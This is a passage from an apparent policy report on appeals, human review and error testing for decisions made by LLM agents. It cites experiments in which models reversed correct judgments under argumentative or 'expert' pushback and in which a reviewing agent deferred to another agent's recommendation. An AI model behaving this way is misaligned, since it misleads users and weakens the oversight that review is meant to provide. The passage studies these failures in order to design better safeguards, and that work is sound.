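Suspending a decision during an appeal prevents harm that a later victory couldn't repair. It also rewards anyone who gains from delay, including a thief who holds an account. Let q be the share of similar appeals that succeed, H the harm from enforcing a wrong decision until the appeal ends, and D the harm from delaying a right one. Suspension does less expected harm when

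q × H > (1 − q) × D

If one appeal in five succeeds, H must be more than four times D. The platform can often avoid this choice by splitting the decision. It could restore the founder's address on 18 March but keep its hold on hard-to-undo changes until the appeal period ends.

A refusal is harder to suspend, because that means granting the request for now. An agency can pay a disputed benefit for two months and try to recover the money later, but a surgeon can't undo an operation. When a grant can't be reversed, a fast decision is better protection. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from a US health policy research group, describes the federal time limits for insurers that require advance approval of treatment. In 2025, these insurers had 72 hours to answer an urgent request and about two weeks to answer an ordinary one.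 A deployer could also set a shorter deadline for urgent appeals than for ordinary ones.

### Fresh decision or review of the record

A reviewer can decide the case afresh, or can ask only whether the original decision was reasonable on the evidence in the file. A fresh decision is the better default for appeals from an LLM agent. Courts often choose the narrower review because the trial judge watched the witnesses and the appeal judges did not, but an LLM agent has usually just read text that the reviewer can read equally well. The narrower review is quicker and encourages people to send everything the first time. A reviewer deciding afresh can still save time by leaving alone the points that neither side disputes.

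If the partner finds the signed agreement on 20 March, six days late, the reviewer should accept it, because otherwise an honest partner would lose the account over the delay. But the platform wants people to produce their evidence early, and it has told the partner exactly which document would help, which makes a forgery easier to plan. The reviewer should therefore ask why the agreement is late and show it to the founder, who may be able to say whether the signature is real.

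People with good cases may also choose not to appeal if an appeal can leave them worse off. The platform stated in its decision that it had not found fraud, and the reviewer shouldn't be able to add a fraud finding just because the partner appealed. If the new document turns out to be forged, the forgery is a separate accusation, and the partner should get notice of it and a chance to reply.

The reviewer must be able to change the outcome. Abiri wants remedies to fix the rule as well as the outcome, so a reviewer who finds the platform's terms unclear should be able to send them back for rewriting.

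### An outside body at the end

A reviewer employed by the deployer is less independent than an outside body. This matters most when the deployer would have to pay if the claimant won. But an outside body costs money, takes longer and knows less about the deployer's systems.

US health insurance offers some evidence that the prospect of outside review also makes insurers more willing to reverse their own refusals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people covered by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans. If one of these plans refuses to approve care in advance and then rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Private plans under Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace do not have this automatic step. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67%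 of the refusals that people appealed, compared with 47% for Medicaid plans and 43% for marketplace plans. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers examine their own refusals more carefully when they expect outside review. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three groups of patients need different treatments.

An automatic referral also helps people who are too ill or discouraged to appeal twice. It would probably be too expensive for the shop's dispute, where a right to ask for outside review within two weeks would be enough. The platform should promise in its terms to follow the result, because the outside bodies under the Digital Services Act can't bind it. It should also have to send the outside body the file. If it doesn't, the outside body can decide based on what the two users provide.

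### Asking the same agent again

The simplest way to set up an appeal is to let the user reply in the same chat. The agent then has the same instructions and records as before, plus its earlier answer and the user's complaint. It will probably repeat any earlier misreading, and if it changes its answer, it may do so because of pressure from the user.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested how often GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed their judgments when prompted again. Each model chose the better answer in 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Repeating the same prompt changed 2 of the 200 judgments, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Follow-ups that argued for the rejected answer reversed 49% of the judgments. Claims that experts disagreed were the most effective, reversing 74%.

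A good appeal overturns wrong decisions much more often than right ones. In the 86 pairs that had human preferences to compare against, these challenges overturned 54% of the wrong judgments and 45% of the right ones. About 68 in every 100 judgments were right at the start. The challenges overturned about 31 of those and corrected about 17 of the others, leaving about 54 right, so 64% of the reversals turned a right judgment into a wrong one. The models' stated confidence did not help identify the errors, since it was always at least 70 out of 100.

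In another version, Dutta and Moharir picked the answer to argue for without regard to the model's judgment, so about half of the challenges agreed with it. The models changed 19% of their judgments but moved no closer overall to the answers that the challenges supported. In about half of the changes, therefore, a model must have dropped its judgment after a challenge that agreed with it. That looks more like a reaction to being questioned than like persuasion. By the same arithmetic, the models changed only about 18% of their judgments when the challenge opposed them, far below 49%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

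Persistence could also affect the result. In a series of three challenges, 10% of judgments differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after a claim about experts, and 19% after an argument. If the partner were the one arguing, the result would depend partly on when they stopped.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and rating chatbot answers is a different task from deciding who owns an account. Suttle and Lillis's court experiment included newer models, and some held to their first answers much better than others. A deployer therefore has to test the model it uses and can't assume a recent one is safe.

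The format of a challenge also affects how often a model accepts it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently. They showed each model the other answer either as a user's reply to its own or beside its own for comparison. The models accepted the other answer more often when it came as a reply. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to give in even when its conclusion was wrong, and a casual remark such as "I think the answer is C" swayed them more than a formal critique.

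An agent that takes any part in an appeal should start in a new session. The deployer can give it the evidence and present the original decision and the partner's objections side by side, without saying that the agent wrote either one.

### A second agent as reviewer

A different agent has no earlier answer of its own to defend or abandon, but it is less clear whether it will disagree with another agent's answer. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated peer review for a scientific conference, using eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent acting as area chair read a paper and four reviews and recommended a decision. Another agent, the program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision.

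The researchers wrote three vague reviews that opposed the conference's real decision on a paper and one specific review that supported it. The program chair agreed with the vague majority in 48% of runs. Some of this reflects the agents' own view of the papers, because they disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time when they saw no reviews. The program chair matched the area chair in 933 of 944 runs, so the extra level changed the result about once in 86 cases. The two chairs had read the same material and might often have agreed without any deference, but either way the second look would have gained an author with a good paper almost nothing.

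Instructions helped somewhat. When Xie and colleagues told the agents to decide independently and to override a recommendation that merely counted votes, the agents sided with the vague majority in 28% of runs instead of 48%. But when the majority's reviews were specific and matched the real decision, the same instructions reduced agreement with the majority from 99% to 91%, and from 99% to 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An instruction to be more sceptical can therefore also cause wrong reversals.

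Agents did much better with facts they could check. In simulated court cases, the researchers put a false statement about the case's history into one lawyer's argument and left the record correct. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings repeated the error. These were real US Supreme Court cases, which the models may have memorized in training, so the rate could be higher in an unfamiliar dispute. Agents explicitly corrected the error in only 9% of cases, or 25% when they had been told their duties.

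Summaries were less reliable. When agents wrote reports on evidence to parliamentary inquiries, 47% of the claims they cited were missing both of the limits the witness had placed on them. This figure is rough because human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as leaving out a limit. It is still a good reason to give the reviewer the original messages, since the first agent can easily summarize "I don't remember agreeing to a transfer" as "the founder denies the transfer".

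A second agent is most useful if it uses a different model and decides before it sees the original decision. Suppose that each agent is wrong in 100 of 1,000 disputes (the numbers are invented). If they make 40 of those mistakes in the same disputes, they will disagree 120 times, and a person who reviews those cases can correct 60 of the first agent's mistakes. If they share 90 mistakes, they will disagree only 20 times, and the person can correct only 10. The second arrangement costs less and looks more consistent, but the person never sees 90 of the first agent's 100 mistakes.

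When the only parties are a claimant and the deployer, the agent could grant appeals by itself and have a person decide any it would reject. That rule doesn't work for the shop, because granting the partner's appeal takes the account from the founder. A person should decide that appeal whatever the second agent recommends. The Digital Services Act's rules on complaints, where they apply, already forbid leaving the decision to software alone.

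### What reversal rates can show

Most people who lose never appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives most of the figures below. The nursing facility figures are from June 2024 and come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), which the medical association PALTmed (2026) summarised.

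| Refusals of advance approval | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, all treatments, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to a skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Government-run Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Government-run Medicare, hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% |
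| Government-run Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% |

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, some only in part. Those reversals came to about 380,000, or 9% of all 4.1 million refusals. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the refusals. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, we can conclude from the appeal figures alone only that between 9% and 98% of all refusals were wrong. The share would be 9% if all the unappealed refusals were correct and 98% if none were.

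Reviewers can estimate how often refusals are wrong by checking a random sample. In HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts reviewed 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. By comparison, more than 80% of appeals succeeded that year.

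Both figures can be right because the people who appeal are not typical. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of refusals, so insurers could have corrected at most 7.5 of the 13 wrong refusals in every 100 through appeals. If insurers had reversed only wrong refusals, people with a wrong refusal would have had to be about 27 times as likely to appeal as other people who were refused, which seems too large a difference. Many appeals probably succeeded because a doctor sent a document missing from the first request, which KFF mentions as a possible reason. In that case, insurers corrected even fewer of the wrong refusals.

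A reversal rate can also rise while an appeal system gets worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and the reviewer always decides correctly. With a simple form, 60 people with wrong refusals and 60 with correct ones might appeal, for a reversal rate of 50%. If the deployer switches to a 20-page form, perhaps only 30 people with wrong refusals and 5 with correct ones will appeal. The reversal rate rises to 86%, but the system corrects 30 mistakes instead of 60.

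Low reversal rates are just as ambiguous, since they could mean that the first decisions are good or that the reviewer approves decisions regardless of merit. Large differences between deployers that handle similar cases are more informative. The American Hospital Association reported that some Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 14% of appealed refusals of inpatient rehabilitation, while others reversed 86%. Patients' needs are unlikely to differ that much, so the insurers are probably applying different standards, either in the first decision or on appeal.

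A deployer can learn more from appeals by recording why people win them. If most people win by sending one missing document, the agent should have asked for it before deciding. If they win on the evidence the agent already had, the agent probably misread it and may have made the same mistake in cases nobody appealed.

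## Making sure human reviewers can correct the agent

The platform promised the former partner that a person would look at the case again. This helps only if that person can notice a mistake and reverse it. A platform can place a reviewer at three points in the process.

- Approving each decision. The reviewer sees every draft before it takes effect. Most drafts are right, so the job is to stay alert for a rare mistake.
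- Deciding escalated cases. The agent or a software rule passes on a case it can't settle, for instance because two runs disagreed. The reviewer knows the case is difficult, but never sees the ones where the agent was confidently wrong.
- Hearing appeals. The loser has said what they think went wrong, so the reviewer knows where to look. Mistakes that nobody appeals stay hidden.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat detecting a system's errors as more demanding than taking over when it reaches its limits. Approving each decision well requires detecting errors, so it is the harder job, though deployers often cite it when they say a human is in charge.

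### How often people follow wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People follow incorrect advice, and they miss problems that the system did not flag. Most experiments measure the first form.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an agency's work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion.

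| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Only four of these questions were easy, so the fall from 75% to 30% is a rough figure. But wrong suggestions did harm at every level of difficulty. The caseworkers also had little idea how accurate their chatbot was; the correlation between their estimates and its actual accuracy was 0.04.

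The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when their chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Suppose an agent is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and its reviewers behave like these caseworkers. They would correct about 19 of the 100 mistakes and change about 244 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones. Real reviewers should do better, because the researchers chose difficult questions and asked people not to look anything up. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is in much the same position as the caseworkers.

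Studies disagree about how often people follow wrong advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, while many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check anything.

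### Can a human-review rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, since they accept bad recommendations and override good ones. He argues that the policies therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and shift the blame from the officials who chose it to the employee who signed off on its decision.

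Green gives the example of a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, which is what the court had worried about.

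He would make an agency explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its human reviewers can do their job. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught automated systems' errors in some settings, so it is more useful to ask what made that possible. They propose four conditions for effective oversight: the person can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions (including being able to stay attentive), and wants to reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight includes developers who watch results across many cases and compliance staff who can order changes. This broader oversight is fairly close to what Green wants, and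 he accepts that better design could improve human review somewhat.

Ho and colleagues reply that officials working without AI make many mistakes too, so an agency should measure whether people or software are more likely to make a wrong decision.

Green's first step is weaker for account disputes than for sentencing. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that a judge can't look up, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whereas a reviewer can look up whether the former partner sent a signed agreement. His second step still applies. Michigan's staff wrongly accused thousands of people because the staff followed the same rules as the software, and no reviewer bound by those rules could have fixed that.

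### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment agency began working with Google in September 2023, when it had a large backlog of appeals. More than 10,000 were still outstanding four years after the pandemic surge, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. A referee, the state employee who decides the appeal, holds a video hearing. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the AI tool compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify.

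According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, officials told reporters that writing a decision would take five minutes instead of several hours "in some cases". The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* later reported that the process takes between 10 minutes and several hours without AI, and that checking the tool's draft takes 10 to 30 minutes. A referee would save nothing on the simplest cases but could save hours on a complicated one, provided that half an hour is enough to check the draft. It may well be enough if the referee who signs the decision also held the hearing, because they already know the evidence.

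Under the $2.6 million contract, the tool's decisions must be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. At exactly 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and the number of wrong rulings would depend on how many of those the referees caught. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The director said the agency had fixed both problems.

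AP (2026) reported on 10 March that Nevada planned to start using the tool within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, says the tool is now in use and that claimants can't opt out. The state does not appear to have published how often referees change the drafts or how many of the resulting rulings are wrong.

A trial in Colorado shows why before-and-after figures alone would not establish whether a tool helps. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers. All eight adjudicators found it useful. But it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and quality reviewers who didn't know which questionnaires had been written with the tool showed no clear preference between those and the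 ones written without it. The same reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the agency had previously sent, by 54% to 31%. They also preferred what the adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to those earlier questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. If the tool had been compared only with past work, it would have seemed responsible for an improvement that the adjudicators also achieved without it, perhaps because they took more care when they knew they were in a trial or had no backlog to clear.

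### Cigna's batch denials

The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to help refuse payment for treatment. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) repeats the allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

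Patients sued Cigna over its use of PxDx. Cigna calls ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In March 2025, a federal judge in California let important legal claims proceed, including one under the state's unfair competition law (Swift, 2025, *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use*). According to Courthouse News, the judge dismissed three plaintiffs because Cigna said the algorithm had not evaluated their insurance claims.

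No court has yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. The two sides said in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask in October 2026 to represent a class of patients, with the last brief on that request due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

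PxDx is not an LLM, and the 1.2-second figure is still only alleged. If the figure is accurate, the doctors didn't have time to form an opinion, even though they had the authority to disagree.

### What a reviewer needs

A review can change outcomes only under certain conditions. The right-hand column applies them to the former partner's appeal.

| Condition | In the partner's appeal |
| --- | --- |
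| Authority to overturn | The reviewer can restore the partner's address without asking the team that runs the agent |
| The underlying evidence | The reviewer reads the log and both people's messages as well as the agent's findings |
| Time | No quota assumes that most reviews end in approval |
| Training | The reviewer has practised on mistakes that this agent has made |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Reversing takes no more work than approving, and doesn't lower the reviewer's rating |
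| A first view | The reviewer records an answer before seeing the agent's |

Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from correcting an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, which makes agreeing easier than overriding. A deployer that wants reasons should ask reviewers for a one-sentence reason whether they agree with the agent or override it.

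Training reviewers and explicitly telling them to verify answers does not eliminate automation bias. Explanations can also increase reliance on wrong answers. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce that reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An agent can make checking easier by linking each finding to the message it came from instead of writing a persuasive paragraph.

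Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite studies in which people relied less on a machine if they decided before seeing its answer. The order may matter less than those studies suggest. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Recording reviewers' first views is still worthwhile because it shows when they change their minds to agree with the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice and reversed their judgment to agree with it 67 times. They were right to do so in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

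### Measuring whether review works

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of the agent's decisions that reviewers change. Like the reversal rate on appeal, it is hard to interpret by itself. Time per case is better for detecting reviews too short to be real, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical file. But a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so the software should also log which documents they opened.

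The most direct way to test whether reviewers can correct the agent is to plant wrong decisions among the real ones and count how many they catch. The deployer can take closed cases with known answers, replace the agent's draft decisions with wrong ones, and make sure the planted cases don't affect anyone. It should plant correct decisions too, because a reviewer who reverses everything would catch every error. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%.

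Let e be the share of decisions the agent gets wrong, d the share of those that reviewers correct, and f the share of right decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors when

e × d > (1 − e) × f

If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers correct 60% of its errors, review reduces total errors only if the reviewers change fewer than 3.2% of its right decisions to wrong ones. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to 0.6%. Requiring reviewers to approve every decision can therefore start to do harm as agents improve, even if the reviewers are as good as before. Escalated cases and appeals should contain a higher share of errors, so the same reviewers are more useful there.

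### How many reviewers

Suppose an agent makes one million decisions a month, of which people appeal 8% and the agent escalates 2%. Each reviewer has 120 hours a month to read cases, after leave, training and meetings. The minutes per case are assumptions that a deployer should replace with its own figures.

| Role | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
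| Approving every decision | 1,000,000 | 12 | 200,000 | 1,667 |
| Deciding escalated cases | 20,000 | 30 | 10,000 | 83 |
| Hearing appeals | 80,000 | 12 | 16,000 | 133 |

Few deployers will hire 1,667 people to approve an agent's decisions. If reviewers spent only 1.2 seconds on each case, three people could do the work, and the deployer could still say that a human had approved every decision.

If the deployer hires 67 people for appeals instead of 133, they have about 8,000 hours in total, or six minutes per appeal. If reading the file takes five minutes, the time left to think about it falls from seven minutes to one. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make experts give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did, their assessments were further from the truth.

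The deployer could keep reviews at 12 minutes each and let people wait. The 67 reviewers would finish about 40,000 appeals a month while another 40,000 joined the queue. After six months, 240,000 people would be waiting, and a new appeal would take about six months to reach the front.

A fault in the agent makes the shortage worse. If it leads to 15,000 extra appeals in one month, the deployer immediately needs another 25 reviewers. Fixing the causes of successful appeals reduces the shortage. If a quarter of appeals succeed because of a document the agent never asked for, asking for it at the start could prevent most of those 20,000 appeals, and the deployer would need up to 33 fewer reviewers.

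## Testing, recording and reopening decisions

Reviewers mostly see cases that someone appeals or escalates, so the deployer has to test the agent to find out how often it is wrong in the rest. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho and colleagues argue that public agencies owe this testing to the people they make decisions about.

### The case for testing as due process

The *Mathews* balancing test includes the risk of a wrong decision. An agency that has never measured its error rate has no figure for that risk, so it can't tell whether another safeguard is worth the cost. Ho and colleagues add that individual challenges do little to improve accuracy across a system. A successful appeal corrects one file, while a lawsuit can affect many. But the federal case over Michigan's fraud detector shrank to four plaintiffs after the court refused to treat the claimants as a class. It came to depend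 largely on the wording of notices, and nobody had to decide how the agency should have designed or supervised the software.

Ho and colleagues also tested state unemployment chatbots. They found them in 25 states and asked each one how to file a claim, which documents to bring, and whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Fourteen gave a helpful answer to the first question, eight to the second and six to the third. New York's award-winning chatbot answered none of them. Five chatbots that used generative AI did better, so Ho and colleagues asked them eleven harder questions. Mississippi's and Indiana's each answered ten correctly, and South Dakota's answered three. Eleven questions are too few to rank the states, but enough to expose mistakes that a satisfaction survey would probably miss. South Dakota's chatbot, for example, counted earnings up to June 2019 for someone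 unemployed between October 2018 and January 2019.

In 1978 Congress's audit office tested the telephone helpline of the IRS, the US tax authority, and found that 87% of answers were correct. In 1987 it found that 38% were wrong or incomplete, but it had changed its questions and sampling, so the two figures don't necessarily show a decline. The IRS disputed some of the methods and in 1988 started its own programme of test calls, which the auditors checked and found reliable. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, but callers waited longer and more calls went unanswered, which the IRS would have missed if it had measured only accuracy.

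The IRS also tried software that told helpline staff which questions to ask a caller. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. Auditors then found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further money until the IRS did more testing.

### Wisconsin's adjudication model

During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency had a backlog of 770,000 claims even after hiring more than 1,300 people. It worked with Google to train a model on past decisions. The model estimated how likely a claim was to be approved when it was on hold because the agency could not immediately confirm eligibility. It either removed the hold, which granted the benefit, or left the claim for a person. Officials said the agency never refused anyone because of the model. The backlog was gone within a month, and the head of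 the unemployment division later said the AI "made no mistakes".

State auditors were less satisfied. According to Ho and colleagues, the agency tested the model before launch but had no proper procedure for monitoring its accuracy afterwards. The model removed 169,257 holds in about six months, and its projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. If those rates apply to the removed holds, about 9,300 to 45,400 removals were wrong. The agency rejected the auditors' call for continued testing, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model.

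Nobody can say whether the model did better or worse than staff. By the federal quality measure, 29% to 33% of unemployment decisions are faulty, but that measure counts procedural flaws such as an inadequate explanation.

### Can testing replace individual rights?

Wisconsin's model illustrates how appeals can miss errors. It could only grant benefits, so its mistakes were presumably wrongful grants, which recipients rarely appeal. An agency that relied on complaints to find mistakes would have concluded that the model made almost none.

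An agency with a low error rate still owes people a hearing, and Ho and colleagues can't mean to deny this when they write that "evaluation is due process". A measured error rate of 2% doesn't show which decisions were wrong, and someone who wrongly lost their benefits still needs a way to get them back.

Testing also depends on whether the platform heard both sides. Suppose it never asked the former partner for their side, and an evaluator later reviews the file. The file contains only a recent change of address and the founder's complaint, so the evaluator marks the decision as correct. The signed agreement exists, but only the partner knows about it. An error rate measured on such files would be too low, and the platform couldn't discover this by reviewing more of them.

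A further problem is that the agency usually tests itself, and Wisconsin's agency could decline to continue testing. Appeals let people outside the agency expose faults it would prefer not to look for. So testing should add to individual rights such as notice and a chance to answer, not replace them. It can show where a deployer could safely spend less, for instance on reviewing a type of claim the agent almost never gets wrong.

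Ho and colleagues also take seriously the objection that it is unfair to test only AI, since many human offices have never measured their own accuracy. If only AI has to pass a test, agencies may keep a bad manual system because nobody examines it. Missouri's food-assistance agency, for example, did not modernise, and it denied people benefits for missing interviews that its understaffed phone lines made almost impossible to arrange. Ho and colleagues would let an agency run a small pilot that measures its staff and the AI at the same time. They think the law already implies a duty to test, but courts have so far not required testing of a whole system.

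### How current agents score

The most detailed test of claim decisions is *InsClaimBench* (2026), which has 3,780 invented car, property and health insurance claims. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each rule that applied to a claim, then separately decided whether to pay and how much. Four claims experts did the same for about a tenth of the claims.

| What had to be right | Six models | Experts |
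| --- | --- | --- |
| A single rule | 87–95% | 94% |
| Every rule in the case | 15–37% | 92% |
| Whether to pay | 74–80% | 97% |
| Whether to pay, and the amount | 48–73% | 96% (amount only) |

The fall between the first two rows is mostly due to the number of rules in each case. A case has about 23 rules, and a model that judges 95.5% of them correctly, with independent mistakes, will get all 23 right in 0.955²³, or about 35%, of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 37%. The experts' figures are odder because they judged 94% of rules correctly and still got every rule right in 92% of cases. Their mistakes must have fallen almost entirely in a few cases, where they got about four in five rules wrong.

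The experts also had the rules and calculation methods in front of them, while the models decided whether to pay without the list of rules, so the comparison probably overstates the gap. Real claim files, with missing pages and contradictory statements, would be harder for both.

In 48% to 67% of cases, a model reached the right payment decision despite misjudging at least one rule. A deployer that checks only payments would count these cases as successes, even though a notice giving the model's reasons could include a false one. *InsClaimBench* also changed facts in each claim to test whether the models' judgments changed accordingly. When a change should have reversed one part of the decision, models that had first judged that part correctly got it wrong 29% to 40% of the time. So an agent that decides a claim correctly may get it wrong once a new document is added to the file.

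In Yu and colleagues' test of regulated customer service, agents often reached the right outcome by the wrong procedure, so results depended heavily on whether procedure was scored as well as outcome. Two models each got the outcome right in 77.5% of tasks, but one got both outcome and procedure right in 22% and the other in 13%. In banking, agents got the outcome right 94% of the time and both right 6% of the time. The scoring rules also affected the results. When GPT-5.4 could file cases itself instead of leaving that to the surrounding software, its score for getting both right fell from 21% to 1%. Most of the fall came from checks on who had filed the case, and without those checks the score was 18%.

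Splitting the work among agents creates another way to fail. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) simulated a bank's checks on new customers with three arrangements: a single agent, a chain of three agents, and a coordinator with several subagents. In the two multi-agent arrangements, agents saw only each other's written summaries. The researchers counted how often a fact one agent had discovered was missing when another agent needed it.

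When a fact had to pass through two handovers, Qwen2.5-32B lost it in 9 of 16 cases in the chain and 22 of 26 under the coordinator. GPT-4.1 mini lost it in 1 of 30 cases in the chain and 1 of 18 under the coordinator. The single agent had no handovers and lost nothing. The bank failed to investigate when the missing fact was a warning sign, and investigated an innocent person when the missing fact cleared the customer, such as a different date of birth from the politician with the same name.

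Both models are old, and only 8 of 596 runs met every requirement, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But this procedure keeps the parties' chats away from the decider by having one agent collect evidence and another decide, which creates the same kind of handover. That is another reason to pass on the original messages as well as a summary. The deployer can test the handover by planting a decisive sentence in a long conversation and checking whether the deciding agent uses it.

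### How many cases to review

A deployer needs its own error rate, because no benchmark has its customers or its rules. It can draw decisions at random, have trained people decide them again without seeing the agent's answer, and count the differences. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

decisions. For an error rate of about 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005², or about 3,000. At 12 minutes each, the review takes 600 hours, which is a month's work for five people. The number hardly depends on how many decisions the agent makes, so 3,000 is enough for a hundred thousand or ten million.

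That sample gives one overall error rate, but the deployer needs separate rates for grants and denials. If only 300 of the 3,000 decisions are denials, and 2% of those are wrong, the margin for denials is about 1.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%. Sampling grants and denials separately is better. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, a true rate of 2% will look like about 3%. Having two people independently review some of the cases shows how large this problem is.

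Random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects 100 decisions in a million, a sample of 3,000 has about a one in four chance of including any of them. The people affected may notice the fault much sooner, which is another reason to make appeals easy to file and to read them.

### Repeated runs and differences between groups

An agent that gives different answers to the same file is treating people arbitrarily, whichever answer is right. The deployer can measure this cheaply by running each sampled case several times. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* with 259 real disputes, including one over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. The disputes came from Polymarket, a betting site where holders of a digital token vote on contested results.

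| Model | Same answer in all three runs | Majority answer matched the final vote |
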